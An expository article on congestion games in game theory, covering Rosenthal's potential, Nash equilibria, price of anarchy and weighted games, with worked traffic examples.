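# Congestion games: equilibrium, efficiency loss, and applications to traffic and resource allocation

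## What is a congestion game?

A congestion game is a game-theoretic model of people or machines competing for shared facilities. Each player picks a set of facilities, and the cost of using a facility depends on how many players have picked it. The standard example is drivers choosing roads, but the model also covers packets on communication links, jobs waiting at servers, and firms or animals crowding into one market or habitat. The American economist Robert W. Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. Nobody coordinates the players, and each tries to minimize only its own cost, so it is not obvious whether their choices will stabilize or how much worse the group does than it would under a planner.

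### The model

Three drivers must cross a bridge and then reach the same town by road A or road B. The load on a facility is the number of players who use it. At load x, the bridge takes x minutes to cross, road A takes 2x minutes, and road B takes x + 2. Road A is faster than road B with one driver on each (2 minutes against 3), equally fast with two, and slower with three.

The general definition, which Etessami, in *Selfish Network Routing, Congestion Games, and the Price of Anarchy*, gives in a few lines, needs a finite set of players, a finite set of facilities, a list of admissible strategies for each player and a cost function for each facility. A strategy is a set of facilities. Here every driver has the same two strategies, {bridge, A} and {bridge, B}. The cost function cₑ of a facility e gives the cost that each of its users bears at each load. Once every player has chosen, there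 is an outcome s, in which facility e has load nₑ(s). Player i then pays the sum of the costs of the facilities in their own strategy sᵢ:

Cᵢ(s) = Σ cₑ(nₑ(s)), summed over every facility e in sᵢ.

With two drivers on A and one on B, each driver on A spends 3 minutes on the bridge and 4 on the road, for a total of 7. The driver on B spends 3 + 3 = 6 minutes.

The social cost is the sum of all players' costs, here 7 + 7 + 6 = 20. Multiplying each facility's load by its cost and adding the results gives the same total, with 3 × 3 for the bridge, 2 × 4 for road A and 1 × 3 for road B. In symbols, the social cost is Σ nₑ(s)·cₑ(nₑ(s)) over all facilities. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gets from the sum over players to the sum over facilities by swapping the order of summation.

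Three drivers with two options each make eight outcomes. The drivers are interchangeable, so only four load splits matter.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Cost to each driver on A | Cost to each driver on B | Social cost | Pure Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | – | 27 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 20 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 19 | yes |
| 0 | 3 | – | 8 | 24 | no |

The usual way to judge an outcome is to add up every player's cost. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) also uses the highest cost to any single player. By that measure the four splits score 9, 7, 7 and 8, so the two middle rows, which differ in total cost, are tied.

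### What the model assumes

The cost of a facility in a congestion game depends on how many players use it, not on who they are. A lorry and a motorcycle therefore add the same amount to the load, which is false on a real road. Weighted games fix this by letting players add different amounts, but they have drawbacks. The cost of a facility also depends only on its own load. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, give two exceptions: cross streets, where traffic on one delays traffic on the other at a junction, and two-way streets, where traffic in one direction slows traffic in the other.

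In a congestion game, all users of a facility incur the same cost. Ten minutes on road A count the same for a commuter who is late for work as for someone out for a drive.

A player's cost is also the sum of the costs of the facilities they use. This suits travel time, since the time a route takes is the total of the times on its roads, but it may not suit other things drivers care about. Correa and Stier-Moses point out that a traveller who dislikes risk may care about how much the total journey time varies from day to day, in which case the cost of a route need not be a sum of separate road costs.

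The basic model also fixes the number of players, so none of the three drivers can stay at home or take the train when the roads fill up. The definition leaves the shape of the cost functions open. Etessami lets them take any integer values, rising or falling with load. For routing, Roughgarden requires them to be non-negative and never to fall as load grows, which is the natural assumption for delay. Falling costs are useful for modeling players who split a fixed bill.

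### Equilibrium and the loss it brings

A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player randomises and no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone. In the example, it is not an equilibrium for all three drivers to take A, because each has a cost of 9 and any one of them could reduce it to 6 by switching to B. Nor is it an equilibrium for all three to take B, because each has a cost of 8 and any one of them could reduce it to 5 by switching to A.

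With two drivers on A and one on B, a driver who moved from A to B would share B with one other, at a cost of 3 + 4 = 7, the same as on A. The driver on B would go from 6 to 9 by moving. No driver gains by moving, so this split is an equilibrium. One driver on A and two on B is also an equilibrium, because the driver on A would go from 5 to 8 by moving, and either driver on B would stay at 7.

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The lowest social cost in the example is 19, so the price of anarchy is 20/19, or about 1.05, and the price of stability is 1. Researchers mostly want the price of anarchy for a whole family of games, such as all those with a given kind of cost function. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) follows the usual convention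 and defines this as the largest price of anarchy of any game in the family.

An outcome that wastes a minute can be stable because selfish players ignore how their choices affect others. Suppose one of the two drivers on A moves to B. Their own travel time stays at 7 minutes, the driver left on A saves 2 minutes, and the driver already on B loses 1. The group saves a minute in total, but the driver who moves saves nothing and so has no reason to switch.

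The example depends on a tie. If road B takes x + 1.99 minutes instead of x + 2, a driver on A in the split with the higher total travel time saves a hundredth of a minute by moving to B. That split is then no longer an equilibrium, but the other still is, so the price of anarchy drops to 1. If road B takes x + 2.01 minutes, only the slower split is an equilibrium, and the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both about 1.05. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) proves that similar ties occur in certain worst-case games with tolls, where players are indifferent between what they do in equilibrium and what they would do in the optimum.

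Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy, in the sense of Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, is a set of probabilities over pure strategies. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their expected cost by changing those probabilities alone. Suppose each of the three drivers tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. A driver on A expects, on average, one of the other two to be there, so the expected cost is 3 + 4 = 7. The expected cost on B is also 7, so no driver gains by changing their probabilities, and the coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium. The expected social cost is 21, which is worse than in either pure equilibrium because all three drivers choose the same road one time in four.

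So the price of anarchy depends on which equilibria we count. Etessami calls the version restricted to pure equilibria the pure price of anarchy. In the example it is 20/19, compared with 21/19 over all mixed equilibria. The restriction makes sense for congestion games because, unlike games in general, they always have a pure equilibrium. Gairing (2014) adopts it for simplicity in *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games* and remarks that many of the results also hold for mixed equilibria.

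### Kinds of congestion game

A game is symmetric if all players have the same strategies to choose from, as the three drivers do. If one driver had to deliver a parcel halfway along road B, that driver's only strategy would be {bridge, B}, and the game would be asymmetric.

In a network game, the facilities are the edges of a graph, and each strategy is a path from the player's origin to their destination. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) defines a symmetric network game as one where all players travel between the same two points. The bridge example is a symmetric network game. In congestion games more generally, a strategy can be any set of facilities, such as the machines and tools that a job needs.

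Singleton games are simpler still, since each player picks exactly one facility. The example becomes a singleton game if we remove the bridge, which leaves a choice between two roads. Every driver crosses the bridge whatever they choose, so removing it takes 3 minutes off every journey but changes nobody's preferences, and the equilibria stay the same. The social costs fall to 18, 11, 10 and 15, and the price of anarchy rises from 20/19 to 11/10, although the loss is one minute in both cases. Including travel time that nobody can avoid brings the ratio closer to 1, which matters when interpreting a price of anarchy for a real city.

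The most important distinction in the theory is between atomic and nonatomic games. An atomic game has finitely many players, each of whom affects the loads. A nonatomic game has a continuum of players, each too small to affect any load alone, so loads can take fractional values. In routing, the equilibrium of a nonatomic game is called the Wardrop equilibrium, in which all used routes between two points have the same cost and no unused route has a lower cost.

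If 3 units of fluid traffic replace the three drivers, the two roads take equally long when 5/3 units use A and 4/3 use B, at 10/3 minutes each. Including the bridge, each trip takes 6⅓ minutes, so the social cost is 19. A planner would send only 4/3 units along A, reducing the social cost to 18⅔. The price of anarchy is therefore 57/56, smaller than in the atomic version.

The second difference is that all equilibria of the fluid game have the same cost. Roughgarden proves this for nonatomic routing games on any given network, so their price of anarchy equals their price of stability. In an atomic game, equilibria can differ in cost, as the splits costing 20 and 19 show. However, Correa and Stier-Moses cite a theorem of Haurie and Marcotte that the Nash equilibria of a network game with finitely many players converge to a Wardrop equilibrium, the equilibrium of the fluid model, as the number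 of players grows.

### Where the idea came from

The traffic problem is much older than the term "congestion game". In 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described carts that spread over two roads until both were equally troublesome to drive, and observed that moving a few of them could improve the traffic. He was making a general claim about industries with diminishing returns, as McDonald (2013) shows in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, although economists now remember the passage as the origin of the congestion charge. Frank Knight refuted the general claim in 1924, and Pigou dropped the road example from later editions. Transport economists returned to it in the 1950s.

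By then traffic research had its own version. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop asked how traffic would divide over alternative routes once a new road opened, given that speeds depend on flows. Wardrop proposed two criteria. The first is that journey times are equal on all routes in use and lower than on any unused route, and the second is that the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop thought equal times quite likely in practice, since drivers would keep switching routes until none could do better, but considered the minimum average the efficient arrangement. The difference between the two was small in a hypothetical example with three routes. In 1956 Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten formulated the equal-time criterion mathematically and proved that such an equilibrium always exists.

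In 1973, Rosenthal studied games with a finite number of players and arbitrary sets of facilities, and proved that every such game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a potential function, whose value changes by exactly as much as a player's cost when that player alone switches strategies.

Work on measuring the efficiency loss came last. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, were motivated by the internet, where no authority directs the traffic, and studied a very simple network of parallel links. Earlier studies had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which assumes that the players somehow coordinate on it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to measure the loss from a lack of coordination, so they used the worst equilibrium instead. They called their ratio the coordination ratio and defined social cost as the expected maximum load on any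 link rather than a sum. The phrase "price of anarchy" appears in the abstract of the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

The ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost later became known as the price of stability. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studies users who build a network together. In that setting, somebody can plausibly propose a design before anyone commits to it, and the best equilibrium is the best proposal from which no user will want to defect.

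## Why does a pure Nash equilibrium always exist?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but some games have none otherwise. Congestion games always have one, even without randomisation. Rosenthal proved this using a potential function that game theorists now call Rosenthal's potential.

### Rosenthal's potential

To compute the potential of an outcome s, take each facility and add its costs at load 1, load 2 and so on up to its current load. Then add the totals of all the facilities:

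Φ(s) = Σ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ(s))], summed over every facility e.

All three drivers in the example cross the bridge, so it adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the potential of every outcome. When two drivers take road A and one takes road B, A adds 2 + 4 = 6 and B adds 3, so the potential is 6 + 6 + 3 = 15.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Bridge | Road A | Road B | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
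| 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

If all three drivers are on A and one moves to B, that driver's cost falls from 9 to 6 and the potential falls from 18 to 15, so both fall by 3. Rosenthal's proof shows that in any congestion game, when a single player switches, that player's cost and the potential change by the same amount.

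Suppose player i switches from strategy sᵢ to sᵢ′ and everyone else stays put. Kesselheim (2020), in *Introduction to Congestion Games*, checks the facilities in four groups:

- If a facility is in neither strategy, its load stays the same and player i pays nothing for it before or after.
- If a facility is in both strategies, its load also stays the same, and player i pays the same for it as before.
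- If a facility is only in the new strategy, its load rises from n to n + 1. The potential gains the term c(n + 1), which is what player i now pays there.
- If a facility is only in the old strategy, its load falls from n to n − 1. The potential loses the term c(n), which is what player i used to pay there.

In each group, the potential and player i's cost change by the same amount. Adding up the groups gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = Cᵢ(s′) − Cᵢ(s), where s′ is the outcome after the switch.

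The potential can also be read as the players' total cost if they arrive one by one and each player's cost is fixed on arrival, so that later arrivals don't raise it. The kth player to reach a facility incurs a cost of c(k) there, and these costs add up to the potential. Take the split with two drivers on A and one on B. If the driver bound for B arrives first, the three drivers' costs are 4, 4 and 7 minutes, in order of arrival. If that driver arrives last, they are 3, 6 and 6. The total is 15 in both cases because each arrival at a facility adds one to its load, whoever the driver is.

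This gives Kesselheim a shorter proof, which places the player who is about to switch last in the queue. The switch doesn't affect the costs assigned to the players ahead, so only the last player's assigned cost changes. That cost is their true cost, because nobody arrives after them. Katz-Bassett (2005), in *Complexity of Computing Equilibria*, gives the same argument and calls the cost assigned on arrival a "pseudodelay", since in the actual game every user of a facility bears its cost at the final load.

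### Why selfish improvement has to end

A congestion game has finitely many players, each with finitely many strategies, so it has finitely many outcomes, and at least one of them has the lowest potential. At such an outcome, no player can lower their own cost by switching strategies, because the switch would lower the potential by the same amount, and the potential is already at its minimum. The outcome is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium.

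The potential also shows that players can reach an equilibrium without any coordination. If they start from any outcome and switch strategies one at a time, each only when the switch strictly lowers their own cost, every switch also lowers the potential. No outcome can repeat, so the sequence must end. It can end only where no player can improve, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. This is called the finite improvement property. Players need not choose their best available move, take turns in a fixed order or know that the potential exists.

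If all costs are whole numbers, as Kesselheim assumes, each improvement lowers the potential by at least 1. The three drivers' potential is always between 15 and 18, so they can make at most three improvements. In large games the number of steps can be enormous.

The property depends on players moving one at a time and only when they strictly gain. In the split costing 20, a driver who moves from A to B takes 7 minutes on either road, so that driver could switch back and forth forever. Simultaneous moves can also go on forever. When all three drivers are on A, each would gain by moving to B alone. If they all move at once, each would then gain by moving back alone, and if they all do that, they are back where they started.

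The proof does not require costs to rise with load. Suppose two colleagues choose separately between a bus, which costs 8 each, and a taxi, whose fare of 12 they share if they both take it. The potential is 12 + 6 = 18 if both take the taxi, 12 + 8 = 20 if only one does, and 8 + 8 = 16 if both take the bus. Both taking the taxi and both taking the bus are equilibria, since switching alone would raise a colleague's cost from 6 to 8 in the first case and from 8 to 12 in the second.

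### Selfish moves minimize the wrong quantity

Both equilibria of the three-driver game have a potential of 15, but their social costs are 20 and 19. The drivers' selfish moves lower the potential to 15, and the drivers then stop at whichever equilibrium they have reached.

The lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* compare the potential with the social cost. A facility with load n contributes c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) to the potential and n × c(n) to the social cost, which is larger when costs rise with load. The difference is the delay that later arrivals in the imaginary queue cause to earlier ones, which selfish players ignore. This difference is 5 minutes in the slower equilibrium and 4 in the faster one.

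Selfish moves can start at the social optimum and increase total travel time at every step. In *Congestion Games*, Endriss (2024) describes ten drivers choosing between two roads, one that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Total travel time is lowest, at 75 minutes, with five drivers on each road, where the potential is 65. Four drivers can then shorten their own trips by leaving the fixed-time road one after another. Their moves lower the potential to 61, 58, 56 and 55, while total travel time rises to 76, 79, 84 and 91. The last driver on the fixed-time road is indifferent, but if that driver also switches, the potential stays at 55 and total travel time reaches 100.

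### Local and global minima

A pure Nash equilibrium is a local minimum of the potential, meaning that no player can lower the potential by switching alone. Any outcome with the lowest potential of all, called a global minimum, is therefore an equilibrium. Some equilibria may not be global minima, because lowering the potential further can require two or more players to switch together.

In the taxi example, the potential has its global minimum, 16, when both colleagues take the bus, and a local minimum, 18, when both take the taxi. They would have to switch together to move from the taxi to the bus, and this would raise their total cost from 12 to 16. So the equilibrium with the lowest potential does not always have the lowest total cost. Still, Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues note in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) that outcomes of minimum potential usually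 have a social cost fairly close to the optimum.

They also prove that all pure equilibria have the same potential if all players have the same strategies, each strategy uses one facility, and costs never fall as load grows. This explains the tie at 15, because the three-driver game meets these conditions once we remove the bridge, which only adds 6 to every outcome.

The taxi example shows that equilibria can differ in potential when costs fall. They can also differ when players have different strategies. Suppose a narrow lane takes 1 minute for one driver but 10 minutes each for two. Ann's only alternative is a 2-minute detour, and Ben's is a different, 5-minute detour. If Ann takes the lane and Ben takes his detour, neither wants to switch, and the potential is 1 + 5 = 6. The same is true if Ben takes the lane and Ann takes her detour, except that the potential is 1 + 2 = 3.

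In nonatomic games an integral replaces the sum in the potential, and every equilibrium is a global minimum, as *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* notes.

### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

An exact potential is a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's cost whenever that player alone switches strategies. A game that has one is an exact potential game. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that every finite exact potential game is equivalent to a congestion game, even though the definition does not mention facilities. Each player's strategies in one game match those in the other one to one, and each player has the same cost in matching outcomes.

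The prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential. In Endriss's version, two prisoners, Rowena and Colin, each serve 10 years if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves 25 years. The potential is 15 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 0 when both defect. If both are cooperating and Colin switches to defecting, his sentence drops from 10 years to 0 and the potential from 15 to 5, so both fall by 10.

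When Rowena switches between cooperating and defecting, her sentence and the potential change by the same amount, so her sentence minus the potential depends only on Colin's choice. If Colin cooperates, the difference is −5 whether she cooperates (10 − 15) or defects (0 − 5). If he defects, it is 20 whether she cooperates (25 − 5) or defects (20 − 0).

The same holds in any exact potential game. Each player's cost is the sum of a part that is the same for everyone and a part that depends only on what the other players do. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes these as a coordination game and a dummy game. In *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*, Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues (1999) give what they call an "easy alternative proof" of the equivalence between congestion games and exact potential games. Building the congestion game only requires finding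 facilities whose costs give each player these two parts.

The construction represents the common part with one facility for each outcome. A player who chooses a strategy uses the facilities of all outcomes in which they play that strategy. The facility of the outcome that occurs is therefore the only one of these that every player uses. Each facility's cost is the potential of its outcome when all players use it, and zero at lower loads, so each player's total cost from these facilities equals the potential of the outcome that occurs.

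The remainder is represented by one facility for each player and each combination of choices the others could make. That player always uses the facility, and each of the others uses it exactly when their own choice differs from the one in that combination. The player is therefore alone on it exactly when the others choose that combination. The facility's cost equals the remainder at load 1 and zero at higher loads, so the player incurs the remainder and the others incur nothing.

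For the prisoner's dilemma, this construction gives eight facilities, one for each of the four outcomes and two for each prisoner. Ten players with two strategies each would need 6,144. The facilities look little like roads, and some become more attractive as more players use them, so the equivalence does not turn every potential game into a realistic traffic model. The equivalence is more useful for carrying theorems from potential games to congestion games. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, use a variant of the construction to extend their results to congestion games. The facilities can even be the edges of a graph. *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* proves that a finite game is equivalent to an unweighted network congestion game if and only if it has an exact potential.

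### Games without an exact potential

In matching pennies, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins a penny from Colin if the coins match, and he wins one from her if they differ. Suppose both show heads. Colin gains by switching to tails, and then Rowena gains by doing the same. Colin then gains by switching back to heads, and so does Rowena after him, which returns them to the start. A potential would have to fall with each of these four switches and still return to its initial value, which is impossible, so the game has no potential. It also has no pure Nash equilibrium, because in every outcome the loser gains by switching.

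Improvements can also cycle in a game that has a pure equilibrium. Endriss gives both players a third option in matching pennies. Each wins 5 if both choose it, and each loses 5 if only one does. Both choosing it is an equilibrium, but players who start with heads or tails will never get there by selfish improvements, because the first to switch would lose 5.

*Congestion and Potential Games* tests whether a game has an exact potential using loops of four switches, in which two players take turns changing strategy and then changing back. A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains add up to zero around every such loop. In matching pennies, the mover gains 2 at each switch, for a total of 8, so the game has no exact potential.

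*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any finite game into a potential part, a harmonic part and a nonstrategic part, which does not affect any player's preferences among their own strategies. The exact potential games are those with no harmonic part, and matching pennies is entirely harmonic.

Some games fail the loop test but still have the finite improvement property, because they have a weaker kind of potential:

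- A weighted potential changes in proportion to the mover's cost, with a fixed positive factor for each player.
- An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as the mover's cost, and to stay the same when that cost does.

Every exact potential is a weighted potential with all factors equal to 1, and every weighted potential is ordinal. A weighted or ordinal potential still guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium and the finite improvement property, because both proofs use only the fact that a selfish improvement lowers the potential.

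If one of the three drivers is late for work and counts every minute double, Rosenthal's potential becomes a weighted potential. When that driver switches roads, their cost changes by twice as much as the potential. The driver still ranks the roads as before, so the equilibria stay the same.

Katz-Bassett gives an example of an ordinal potential in which people choose between a red team and a blue team. Each pair has a warmth score, positive for friends and negative for enemies. A person's score is their total warmth towards teammates minus their total warmth towards the other team. Their payoff is 1 if the score is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. The sum of everyone's scores is a potential, which rises here because players are maximizing a payoff rather than minimizing a cost. Someone who switches to the better team raises their payoff from −1 to 1, but the potential may rise by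 much more.

One game in *Congestion and Potential Games* fails the loop test because the movers' payoff gains around a loop add up to 4 instead of zero. The game still has an ordinal potential, and players who keep making selfish improvements always reach its one pure equilibrium.

Every finite game with the finite improvement property has a function that decreases with each selfish improvement. One such function assigns to each outcome the number of steps in the longest sequence of improvements starting there. It decreases because, after any improvement, the longest remaining sequence is at least one step shorter.

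## When do unequal players break the guarantee?

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium when each player adds one unit to the load and all players on the same facility bear the same cost. A road that carries lorries, commuters and delivery fleets meets neither condition. Whether a pure equilibrium still exists depends on how the players differ and on the shape of the cost functions.

In a weighted game, player i has a weight wᵢ > 0, and the load on a facility is the total weight of its users. For example, a car might have weight 1 and a lorry weight 2. Both take the same time on the same road, and each player's cost is their travel time multiplied by their weight. Multiplying by weight affects the social cost but doesn't change which route a player prefers, because a player has the same weight on every route.

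### Adding players in a different order

The short proof for Rosenthal's potential sets each player's cost by the load when they arrive, and treats the player who is about to switch as the last to arrive. This works only if the order of arrival does not affect the total, and with weighted players it can. Suppose a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 share a road that takes x² minutes at load x. If the car arrives first, the assigned times are 1 and 9, a total of 10. If the lorry arrives first, they are 4 and 9, a total of 13. Multiplying each time by the player's weight still gives different totals, 19 and 17.

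On a road that takes x minutes, multiplying by weight does help. The total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 if the car comes first and 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 if the lorry does. The same is true of every affine cost ax + b. When players i and j are neighbours in the queue, whoever comes second pays an extra a·wᵢ·wⱼ because of the other, so swapping them leaves the total unchanged. Repeated swaps produce any order we like. For one facility the total is

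a × (sum of wᵢ² over its users + sum of wᵢwⱼ over pairs of users) + b × load.

Now we can put the switching player last again, so the total over all facilities changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. Every weighted game with affine costs therefore has a potential, a pure equilibrium and the finite improvement property, even if a or b is negative. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis proved this in 2004. Their potential, in the form Gairing gives, is twice the sum above.

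*Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (2020) extends the ordering argument to affine costs that also depend on the load on other facilities. These effects must be symmetric, so a unit of load on either of two streets must add the same delay to the other. Two cross streets with equal priority might qualify, but a side street and the main road it gives way to would not.

### A car and a lorry that never settle

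Affine costs are a narrow class, and with quadratic costs a pure equilibrium may not exist. Libman and Orda gave the first example in 2001, according to Milchtaich's *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (2015). Fotakis and colleagues found another, as did Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005). In Gairing's version, two players, here a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2, travel from s to t through a network with two intermediate junctions, v and w.

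| Road | Minutes at load x |
|---|---|
| s to t | 47x |
| s to v | 3x² |
| v to t | x² + 44 |
| s to w | x + 33 |
| w to t | 13x |
| v to w | 6x² |

This gives four routes: direct (s–t), upper (s–v–t), lower (s–w–t) and zigzag (s–v–w–t). The next table lists one vehicle's travel time on each route when the other vehicle's route is fixed.

| Vehicle choosing | Other vehicle's route | Direct | Upper | Lower | Zigzag |
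|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Direct | 141 | 48 | 47 | **22** |
| Car | Upper | 47 | 80 | 47 | **46** |
| Car | Lower | **47** | 48 | 75 | 48 |
| Car | Zigzag | **47** | 72 | 73 | 120 |
| Lorry | Direct | 141 | **60** | 61 | 62 |
| Lorry | Zigzag | 94 | 75 | **74** | 120 |

Whatever the lorry does, the car's best route is direct or zigzag, so the car must take one of those in any equilibrium. If the car goes direct, the lorry takes the upper route (60 minutes instead of 61), and the car then saves a minute by switching to the zigzag (46 instead of 47). If the car takes the zigzag, the lorry takes the lower route (74 instead of 75), and the car then saves a minute by switching back to the direct road (47 instead of 48). These moves repeat in a cycle, so no pure equilibrium exists.

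Goemans and his co-authors suggest judging such a game by its long-run average social cost. They define a sink equilibrium as a set of outcomes in which best-reply moves can lead from any outcome to any other, but never out of the set. Here the sink consists of the four outcomes in the cycle. With the lorry's time counted twice, their social costs are 167, 196, 196 and 169. If the next player to move is chosen at random, the average is 182, while the lowest social cost in the game is 167.

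Each move in the cycle saves only one minute, so the drivers are never far from an equilibrium. *Approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* proves that with quadratic delays there is always an outcome in which no player's delay is more than 4/3 of what it would be after switching. A small change to a road's travel time can also restore an equilibrium. Milchtaich's own two-player example has no pure equilibrium when one road takes 9x²/8 minutes, but exactly one when that road takes 10x²/9 minutes.

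### Which cost functions are safe

Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, determined exactly which cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium whatever the weights, the strategies and the number of players. They assume that costs are continuous functions of load, but not that they are positive or rise with load. A set of such functions gives the guarantee in only two cases:

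- every function in the set is affine, or
- every function has the form a·e^(φx) + b, where a and b may differ between facilities but φ may not.

Exponentials work for much the same reason as affine functions. For a fixed φ > 0, we multiply player i's time by 1 − e^(−φwᵢ) instead of by wᵢ. A player who arrives at load L then contributes a(e^(φ(L+wᵢ)) − e^(φL)), plus a constant that does not depend on the order. When we add these contributions, the intermediate terms cancel and only the final load matters. If a road takes 2ˣ minutes, for example, the multipliers are ½ for the car and ¾ for the lorry, and the total is 7 in either order. φ has to be the same on every road because each player needs one multiplier for the whole game.

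For any other continuous function, Harks and Klimm show how to build a three-player game without a pure equilibrium. Their example has six facilities, f₁ to f₆, each of which takes x³ minutes to cross when the total weight on it is x. A car of weight 1 chooses between {f₁, f₂, f₃} and {f₄, f₅, f₆}, and a lorry of weight 2 between {f₁, f₂, f₄} and {f₃, f₅, f₆}. A second car, also of weight 1, always uses {f₃, f₄}. If the first car and the lorry both pick the first set on their list, or both pick the second, the car takes 62 minutes and the lorry 81. Otherwise the car takes 66 minutes and the lorry 80. As in matching pennies, the first car does better when the choices match and the lorry does better when they differ.

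The condition is weaker for games with only two players. The guarantee then holds if and only if every cost function is monotonic (never falling or never rising) and any two non-constant ones are related by c₁(x) = a·c₂(x) + b for some constants a and b. For example, a car and a lorry would always have an equilibrium if the travel time on every road were a multiple of x² plus a constant. The network above doesn't meet this condition because it mixes quadratic and linear costs.

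The guarantee fails for a function from the US Bureau of Public Roads that traffic engineers commonly use, in which delay grows with the fourth power of load. Harks and Klimm point out that three drivers of unequal weight can then lack a pure equilibrium even if all roads are identical. The guarantee also fails for the standard formula for queueing delay at a router. Restricting strategies to paths in a network hardly helps, because for strictly positive costs the characterisation also holds for directed networks, and for undirected networks with at least four players.

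### Which networks are safe

A weighted game also always has a pure equilibrium if every player uses just one facility and costs never fall as load grows, whatever the shape of the cost functions otherwise. A player who moves to a faster road delays only the drivers already on it, and their travel time is now the same as the mover's, which is less than the mover's time before the switch. So if we list everyone's travel times from longest to shortest, each improvement makes the list smaller in dictionary order, and improvements must end. This result covers lorry drivers choosing among parallel roads and players choosing servers for jobs of different sizes. Ackermann and colleagues, whose work Harks and Klimm cite, extended it to some strategies that use several facilities, such as choosing any three from a list.

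Few networks beyond parallel roads guarantee a pure equilibrium. Milchtaich considers weighted games in which some roads may be closed to some players, costs never fall with load, and lighter players have at least as many routes as heavier ones. The only networks that always have a pure equilibrium in these games are parallel roads, a few small networks made from three parallel roads by moving the ends of one of them, and chains of these. Larger networks can lack one because every finite game is equivalent to some weighted network game, including matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

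### Drivers with different tastes

Players may also have equal weights but different costs on the same facility. For example, one driver may hate queues while another minds only the distance. Some of these differences are harmless. If a driver dislikes a tunnel by the same amount however busy it is, we can add that amount to Rosenthal's potential whenever the driver uses the tunnel, and the proof still works. Problems arise when players disagree about how much worse a facility gets as it fills.

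Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, allows any such disagreement but has each player choose a single facility from a common list. A pure equilibrium still exists as long as no player likes a facility more when it is busier. The proof adds players one at a time. A newcomer picks their best facility, which may prompt one of its users to move to another, where someone else may then leave, and so on. Only one facility has an extra user at any point, and each player who moves has chosen that facility despite the extra user, so they will not want to move again during that chain. Each arrival therefore sets off a finite chain of moves, and n players reach an equilibrium in at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

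Improving moves in the full game can still form a cycle. Suppose Mia and Tom choose among three roads and have the following costs.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1 alone, 4 shared | 2 | 3 |
| Tom | 2 | 1 alone, 4 shared | 3 |

Mia starts on road 3 and Tom on road 2. Mia moves to road 2, so Tom moves to road 3. Mia then moves to road 1, Tom joins her there, she moves to road 3, and he moves back to road 2. Both players are now where they started, and every move lowered the mover's cost, so no potential exists. There is still an equilibrium, with Mia on road 1 and Tom on road 2. With three players, even best replies can cycle. But from any starting point some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium, so players who move one at a time in random order will reach one with probability 1.

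If players differ in both weights and costs, a pure equilibrium may not exist even when each player uses only one facility. Milchtaich gives an example with three facilities and three players of weights 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 wants to be on facility 3 exactly when player 3 is not there, player 2 exactly when player 1 is not, and player 3 exactly when player 2 is not. If player 1 is on facility 3, player 2 stays off, so player 3 joins, and player 1 should leave. If player 1 is off it, player 2 joins, so player 3 stays off, and player 1 should join.

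Milchtaich had animals in mind as well as traffic. In a 1979 experiment, six sticklebacks were fed at both ends of a tank, and on average they divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each end. The theorem predicts that an equilibrium exists for any number of feeding places, even if the fish prefer different foods, provided that all fish at the same place eat equally fast. If some fish are stronger competitors and there are more than two places, there may be no equilibrium.

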